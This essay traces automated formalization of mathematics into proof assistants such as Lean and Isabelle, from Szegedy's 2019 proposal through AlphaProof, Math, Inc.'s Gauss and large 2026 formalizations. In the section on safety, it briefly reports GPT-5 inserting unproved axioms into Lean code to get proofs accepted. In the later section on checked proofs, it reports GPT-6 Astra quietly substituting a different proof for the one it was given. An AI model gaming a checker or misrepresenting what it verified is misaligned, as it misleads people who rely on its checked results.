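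Codex's most common error was failing to connect an ordinary phrase, such as "the greatest possible value", with Isabelle's way of expressing it. The problem gets worse in advanced mathematics. When Codex translated the theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact (compactness generalizes being closed and bounded), it introduced a collection of compact sets and combined them with the symbol for multiplying numbers. Isabelle has a separate construction for products of spaces, which also needs a set of labels for the spaces, and Codex supplied neither. A mathematician would know from context which kind of product to use.

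A better prompt sometimes helped. Codex mishandled a problem about a "linear function", but translated it correctly when the prompt included a related example that explained what a line is. Codex did better at translating Isabelle into English, getting 29 of 38 statements more or less right, though by a looser standard. Szegedy had suggested this kind of back-translation in 2019 as a way to check results.

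### Practising on translations

Wu and colleagues next had Codex translate 3,908 MATH problems into formal statements for training a neural prover. Isabelle accepted 3,363 of the statements as well formed. The prover tried to prove these, trained on the proofs it found, and tried again. After each round, they tested it on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems that people had formalized, half of them reserved for the final test.

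| Prover | Translated problems proved | miniF2F validation | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on translations | 782 | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| After one round | 1,011 | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| After two rounds | | 37.3% | 35.2% |

The training therefore added 5.3 percentage points on the test. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 29.6% to 35.2%, but 29.6% was a different system's record. The training problems also resembled the test problems, since 260 of the miniF2F problems come from MATH as well.

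Isabelle accepted 86% of the translations, but judging by the hand check, only about a quarter had the same meaning as the original problem. Training on them improved the prover anyway, because it could still learn something about proving from a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The gain is therefore good evidence that machine translations make useful exercises, but not that they are faithful.

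Very little of the 2019 design remained, because a model could now read text and write formal statements directly. A translator needed only a handful of matched examples to get started, provided that the model had already been trained on a large part of the internet. But the experiment completed only half of Szegedy's loop. Codex stayed the same throughout, so a better prover did not produce a better translator. Codex also translated only statements, and Wu and colleagues expected that translating whole theories, with their own definitions, would require new ideas.

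### From an informal proof to a formal one

Textbooks print proofs under their theorems, and Szegedy's first design had made no use of them. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, did. Their method starts from a problem that people have already stated formally, and has three steps:

1. **Draft.** A person or a language model writes an informal proof. The models write up to 100 per problem.
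2. **Sketch.** Codex turns the draft into an outline in Isabelle that states the main steps without proving them. The prompt contains three worked examples, in which each formal step follows a comment with the matching piece of the informal proof.
3. **Prove.** An automated prover tries to fill every gap. It runs 11 standard tactics and then Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls several outside provers. If one gap stays open, the attempt fails.

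Suppose the problem is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof completes the square: (a − 5/28)² cannot be negative, and multiplying it by 28 gives almost the expression required. In simplified notation, the sketch looks like this:

```
(a - 5/28)² = a² - (10/28)a + (5/28)²     gap
0 ≤ a² - (10/28)a + (5/28)²               gap
0 ≤ 28a² - 10a + 25/28                    gap
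0 ≤ 28a² - 10a + 1                        gap  (25/28 is less than 1)
10a ≤ 28a² + 1                            gap
```

Each gap is a routine calculation, and the hard part, thinking of the square, came from the draft.

| Method | miniF2F test |
|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% |
| Sketches without an informal proof | 34.0% |
| Full method, drafts by a language model | 38.9% |
| Full method, drafts by people | 39.3% |

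The language model in the third row is the largest version of Minerva, which Google had trained on mathematical text. Its drafts were nearly as useful as human ones, which is probably the most important result because it meant the method could work on problems without a written solution. The near-doubling from 20.9% is less impressive than it looks, because sketches that Codex wrote without an informal proof account for 13 of the 18 points gained, and the method had 100 attempts at each problem. Another system had reached 41.0% on the Lean version of the benchmark, though results from different proof assistants are only loosely comparable.

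The method also avoids the problem of faithfulness, because people wrote the formal statement and a bad translation of the proof can only waste time. Szegedy was not an author of the paper on this method, but four of his co-authors on the earlier translation paper were (Jiang, Wu, Wenda Li and Mateja Jamnik). The later paper also cites his 2020 argument for extracting formal mathematics from informal sources.

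### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind applied the same idea on a much larger scale in AlphaProof, which it described in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A version of the company's language model Gemini translated about a million problems from natural language into Lean. A second network, the solver, then searched for a proof or disproof of each one. It learned from each success using AlphaZero's method and became able to solve harder problems.

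| | Szegedy's proposal | Wu and colleagues | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Images of pages | 3,908 problems as text | About a million problems as text |
| Formal statement | Search finds a theorem near a predicted embedding | Codex writes it | Gemini writes it |
| If a translation is false | Cannot happen, since every candidate already has a proof | The search fails and the prover learns nothing | The solver can disprove it and learn from that |
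| What improves with practice | The reader and the prover | The prover | The solver |

Allowing disproofs improved on the 2022 experiment because the solver could also learn from false translations. It does not help with translations that are true but misstate the original problem. Google DeepMind describes a loop in which only the solver learns from the proofs. Szegedy's central claim, that translating and proving would keep improving each other, remained untested.

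At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, people had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation does little harm in training, but in the contest it could have led the systems to solve the wrong problem. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

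Google DeepMind's detailed credits for AlphaProof do not name Szegedy, Wu, Rabe, Bansal or Jiang. They show only more distant connections: DeepMind thanks Wenda Li for support and advice, and lists as a key contributor Lei Yu, who had written a paper on formal proofs with Li and Wu in 2020. DeepMind also had its own earlier work on AlphaZero and theorem proving. Eser Aygün, a past contributor to AlphaProof, had published work in 2021 on proving theorems with hindsight experience replay. AlphaProof fits Szegedy's argument well, but that doesn't show that his work led to it.

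All these scores are now of historical interest, because by 2025 the best provers solved nearly every problem in miniF2F. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad. One of these systems, a version of Gemini, worked entirely in natural language, which counts against Szegedy's view that autoformalization is the fastest path to general reasoning. Researchers have meanwhile applied formal proof to larger jobs, some of them in software, the field that first drew Szegedy to theorem proving. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal.

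### Colleagues, co-authors and xAI

"Szegedy's group" includes people who worked with him in different ways. Rabe and Bansal were his colleagues at Google Research. Bansal worked with him from HOList to skip-tree training in 2020, and Rabe was still at Google for the 2022 translation paper. Wu, who led that paper, held posts at Google and Stanford.

Jiang was then a graduate student at Cambridge with a studentship from Peterhouse, one of its colleges, and he listed no position at Google. He had already worked with Li, Han and Wu on language models for Isabelle in 2021, on a paper that Szegedy did not co-write. By October 2022 he was at both Cambridge and Meta AI. His connection to Szegedy seems to have been mainly through Wu, and it would be wrong to call him Szegedy's student.

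Wu, too, worked on more than translation. He co-authored *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024), which presented the first AlphaGeometry. The system generated millions of its own theorems because translating human geometry proofs takes so much work. By the following year, when Weng, Du and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models*, other researchers were also using autoformalization to check what language models produce.

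In 2023 Szegedy and Wu left Google and became two of the twelve founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Wu led its reasoning teams, according to Wayt in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*. Szegedy left in February 2025, as Fortune reported in *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), and Wu left a year later. Szegedy returned to autoformalization at Math, Inc., a start-up.

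## Companies, large formalizations and disputes, 2025 and 2026

Szegedy left xAI to become chief scientist of Morph Labs, a start-up run by Jesse Han. Han had earlier helped improve a theorem prover using the Google group's skip-tree data. In June 2025 Morph's system Trinity produced a Lean proof of a theorem by Nicolaas de Bruijn. The theorem implies that the abc conjecture, a claim about whole numbers with a + b = c, holds for almost all such numbers. Han and Szegedy continued the work at Math, Inc., an autoformalization company. In *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the company lists the 3,500-line de Bruijn proof as its first milestone.

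Szegedy gave another reason for the programme in a September 2025 interview on the TWIML AI Podcast, where he argued that formal reasoning would make AI safer. A language model's ordinary reasoning may contain errors or be manipulated. If the model has to reason formally, people can rely on the result without trusting the model, because the kernel checks every step.

This is plausible for tasks that people can specify exactly, such as proving a theorem or showing that a program never leaks a key. It helps less with the many things AI systems do that nobody has specified formally, and a proof cannot show that the specification was right. A model may also get around the check. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, a forum thread that Auguste Poiroux opened in 2025, the mathematician Matthew Ballard recalled that Szegedy had described GPT-5's tendency to insert axioms into Lean code. Lean accepts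 an axiom without proof, so a model can "prove" anything by assuming it. This is easy to catch, since Lean can list every axiom a proof uses.

### What Gauss did and what people supplied

Math, Inc.'s system, Gauss, is an agent: it writes Lean code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. The company gave few technical details, and Rute thought it might be using existing language models without training its own. Gauss's first large result, in September 2025, was the strong form of the prime number theorem. The theorem estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x, by a standard integral Li(x). The strong form also limits the error, for some constants C and c:

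|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · x · e^(−c√(log x))

The formalization took about three weeks and ran to about 25,000 lines. An earlier volunteer project led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had spent about 18 months on a version with a weaker error bound. Rute thought the comparison a little unfair, because many of the volunteers had joined to learn Lean.

Gauss also had a lot of help. It worked from a blueprint, an outline in ordinary mathematical language that splits a proof into small lemmas and records which depend on which. Poiroux, who had helped launch the company, said people wrote the blueprint, though a language model supplied some of its informal proofs. Adam Topaz, another Lean user, said an ordinary proof would leave most of the blueprint's lemmas unstated. When Gauss got stuck, it reported whether the formal statement was wrong, the step was too big or the informal statement was false,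 and mathematicians then added intermediate steps. They also checked the most important formal statements by hand and adapted three of the seven main files from the volunteer project.

Rute gave a toy example of what the hand checks were for:

```
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean treats these as natural numbers, for which division rounds down, so 1/2 is 0. The theorem is true but useless to anyone who needs a fact about fractions. Poiroux confirmed that such errors had occurred a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemmas in later steps and sometimes used them, which only partly supports Szegedy's view that mistakes come to light once later work depends on them.

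The next project, a harder one, was to formalize proofs about sphere packing. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions, and soon afterwards she and four colleagues solved the problem in 24. In 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began to formalize the eight-dimensional proof with several others. By February 2026 they had a detailed blueprint and a large body of code. The team expected to need another six months, but Gauss proved everything that was still missing in five days. It then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, starting from the published paper and searching the literature for what it needed. The full project, including the human team's code, came to about 200,000 lines, down from a peak of 500,000.

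In *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread that Hariharan opened in 2026, Poiroux wrote that the company had given Gauss no mathematical hints this time and had not changed the blueprint. He shared the version Gauss started from but not the history of Gauss's work, so outsiders cannot check this. Chris Birkbeck, a member of the human team, believed that people had made all the key definitions. He had another AI model list the 161 definitions that Gauss added, and most were trivial. One was a less general version of something already in Mathlib.

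The 24-dimensional proof is the closest Gauss came to what Szegedy had proposed in 2019, which was to turn a paper into a checked proof. That result builds on the eight-dimensional one, as Avigad (2026) notes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, so Gauss did not start from scratch. It is hard to tell how much of Gauss is Szegedy's own work. Poiroux answered the technical questions in public, while Han and the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman gave the talks.

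### Formalizations by others

| Project | Time | Lines | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology textbook (Urban) | Two weeks | 130,000 | The book, prompts and a basic library |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Eleven days | 13 million | The one-line statement |
| A 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vicol | About 36 hours | 270,000 | The paper and instructions for the agents |

Urban reported on the topology textbook in January 2026, a month before the sphere-packing announcement. He ran an ordinary commercial language model in a long loop with a proof checker, and the two weeks of work cost about $100 in subscriptions. The checker was Megalodon, which few people use, so the result did not depend on Mathlib or on the large amount of Lean code available for training. Urban had been pursuing autoformalization since before Szegedy entered the field, and he did this work without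 anything from Math, Inc.

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about five times as long as all of Mathlib. Asher (2026) reports in *Formalize everything, now!* that Anthropic itself says the code is much longer than necessary. Many of its background results cover only the cases that Fermat's theorem requires, so they are hard to reuse. Compiling the whole proof takes about five and a half hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant of about £934,000 to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, praised the achievement and continued his own formalization of a more modern proof.

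In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), Scott Armstrong, a mathematician in Paris, describes how he and his collaborators formalized several results on fluids and related equations in two or three weeks, including papers of his own. One AI model coordinates up to twelve others. It maps out which statements depend on which, has the important ones written in Lean, and freezes them so that the other agents cannot change them. Cheap models then write most of the proofs. He estimates that they get about 80% right, and stronger models repair the rest. He used a server with many processors and several $200 AI subscriptions.

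This comes closer than Fermat's Last Theorem to answering Rute's 2020 doubt that a machine would formalize his research within ten years. Few people other than their authors had explained Armstrong's papers, and Armstrong, as an author, is well placed to judge whether the frozen statements mean what he intended.

### What remains hard

Armstrong chose his own projects, so his successes do not show how often such a method fails. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources. For each theorem, each model received an expert's formal statement, the informal proof and up to $200 of computing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved 281 theorems and the next best model proved 211, while 59 theorems were not proved by any model.

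Success depended on how much supporting theory the model had to build before it could prove the theorem, and the branch of mathematics made little difference. In Astra's successful solutions, 94% of the relevant proof code was in supporting definitions and lemmas. Across all the models, the average success rate was 66.4% on tasks with one gap to fill and 32.5% on tasks with several.

On the 230 tasks with a single gap, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 163 when it could test and revise its code, but only 6 when it had to answer in one attempt. Feedback from the checker, on which Szegedy had always relied, was therefore essential. Having the informal proof made little difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to how much mathematics the models had already learned. Szegedy wanted machines to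 learn from human texts, and these models had done most of that learning in training. But when given a formal statement, they often found their own proof instead of translating the textbook's.

Experts wrote all of the benchmark's statements, so it does not test whether a model can write faithful ones. It also does not test whether anyone would want to reuse the code.

### Credit and secrecy in the sphere-packing project

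In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Hariharan recalled that Math, Inc. had shared some results with his team in the autumn of 2025, but "then the communication stopped." The team did not know whether the company was still working on the problem. They had set aside part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis, and then the company finished it.

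Poiroux replied that Math, Inc. was too small to help the project and improve Gauss at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It later tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised when the test produced the whole proof. He admitted that "in the excitement" they had not fully considered the consequences, and promised more care. His answer explains the silence over the winter, but not why the company ran the test without telling the people whose blueprint it was using.

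Credit was easier to settle than the quality of the code. Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided mathematics, reported in March that Math, Inc. had worked with the team on the announcements and had promised to help improve the code. He was cautiously optimistic then, but much less so by October. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that the company had tried to "hijack" the project. The team had thrown away the machine's code for the eight-dimensional proof after finding that cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again.

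Patrick Massot, a topologist and formalization expert, said that AI companies, "especially MathInc", would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" (quoted in Baez, 2026, *AI and formalization*). He said nobody would then get the better understanding of mathematics and easier access to it that he hoped formalization would bring. He advised young people to choose less glamorous projects that companies were less likely to destroy.

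The sphere-packing project does not support the prediction, because the team continued with its own version, using plenty of AI. His worry about young people is more justified. Hariharan and Viazovska could accept coming second, but a student who needs a thesis or a first publication may not be able to.

### How fast to formalize everything

Lichtman, who had worked on the prime number theorem with Math, Inc., proposed a Mathematics Autoformalization Project and compared it to the Human Genome Project. He estimated that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean. Asher endorsed the plan and said it should produce a public library that defines each concept once, proves each result once and links every formal statement to its informal source.

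His best argument is the amount of extra work needed without one. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is short but relies on class field theory, a large part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, and one that assumed nothing took 1.2 million. Other projects will need the same background, and each group now builds its own.

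Avigad and colleagues also want to see nearly all of mathematics formalized with AI, but they object to doing it as fast as possible. Hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem or the sphere-packing results, so in their view a formal proof adds something only if people can use it to explore, generalize and reorganize the subject. "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all", they wrote, because it wastes money and discourages anyone from doing the job properly. They fear that one grand failure could set the field back by decades.

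The two sides are closer than the titles of their essays suggest, since Asher also complains that the Fermat code is hard to build on. They differ over whether to start now and improve the library along the way. The discarded sphere-packing code supports Avigad and colleagues, although it is a single case and Gauss wrote it in February, before most of the year's progress. If cleaning up code becomes as easy as writing it, much of their objection will no longer apply. Clumsy code would still make a poor library for mathematicians, but it may be good enough for Szegedy's original purpose of training provers, since even mistranslated problems helped the 2022 prover.

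### What a checked proof shows about the text

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time when a suitable force acts on the fluid. It published a long paper with a Lean formalization. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argued that the Lean code does not verify the argument in OpenAI's paper.

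They explain the problem with a small example. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The claim is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and someone offers this proof:

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative.

The claim is true but the proof is wrong. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and x − 1 is negative when x is less than 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the flawed proof in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean checked a different proof from the one they had supplied.

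Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the Lean code is weaker because it needs m + 5. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in the code. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that it needs the same scrutiny as any other paper.

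They are right about this. They also make the more dramatic claim that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it. The claim concerns the worst possible cases, so it gives no estimate of how often a translator will go wrong on the papers mathematicians actually write.

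Buzzard took up the other half of the question, whether the formal theorem is the one the paper announces. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he set out questions to ask before relying on machine-written code, starting with whether the formal statement matches the informal one. He gave this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
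```

The statement is false, despite looking right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any attempt to prove it will fail, which will expose the mistake. Rute's 1/2 < 1 is more dangerous because it has a proof, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

In advanced mathematics, even reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The start-up Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and he thought the strongest evidence that they were correct was that Axiom's code proved the theorem. His reasoning matches Szegedy's 2019 argument that a mistranslated theorem often has no proof. The argument is persuasive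 for a theorem this intricate, because a wrong definition would probably make the list incorrect.

Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of the 290 does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the middle of the paper. Buzzard expected most of the collection to pass his tests, but nobody had yet run them on many of the papers.

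### Understanding and airplanes

By 2026 Michael Harris, who had asked in 2021 what "human-level" mathematics was supposed to mean, was attacking Math, Inc. by name. In *this years nasem meeting*, a post on his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, he objected to Han being on the programme of a meeting about organizing mathematical knowledge. He compared this to the Federal Reserve asking the bank robber Willie Sutton to discuss the future of banking.

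Harris had already taken the deeper complaint from William Thurston, who held that mathematics exists to produce understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a start-up, explains why AI makes this complaint urgent. Mathematicians reward theorems, he argues, because solving a hard conjecture used to be good evidence that someone had found a new idea. His own reputation rests on one such solution, but he is prouder of two definitions that made it possible, which are in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. Once a machine can prove a theorem without producing a concept that people can use, rewarding theorems no longer rewards new ideas.

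In *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?*, an essay dated 3 October, Szegedy (2026) compares mathematics to an unmapped wilderness. Mathematicians explore it on foot and win the most admiration for climbing rocks that everyone before them had failed to climb. The rocks are conjectures. He agrees that most are not very interesting in themselves and says people climb them to test their tools. AI companies have now arrived by airplane and planted flags on the summits, which he calls a technical demonstration or PR that "will get old quickly".

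He disagrees with the critics about what comes next. In his analogy, better airplanes will reach the real mountains and map whole regions. Once flights are cheap, satellites will survey the entire terrain and large companies will extract its minerals, meaning uses outside mathematics. The explorers will protest that this is commerce and no longer exploration. "They will be right, but it won't change much", he writes. People will still climb for pleasure, but the old thrill will be gone. He compares the loss to his last day of school in Hungary, when he felt relieved for two hours that competitions and exams were over, then sad for days.

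Szegedy names Lichtman among those working toward the same vision. The essay responds better to people who doubt the machines' abilities than to Bessis, who sees little value in machine-produced mathematics that mathematicians cannot understand. Two weeks later, Avigad and colleagues called OpenAI's latest mathematics astonishing and important, but described most of the papers explaining it as impenetrable.
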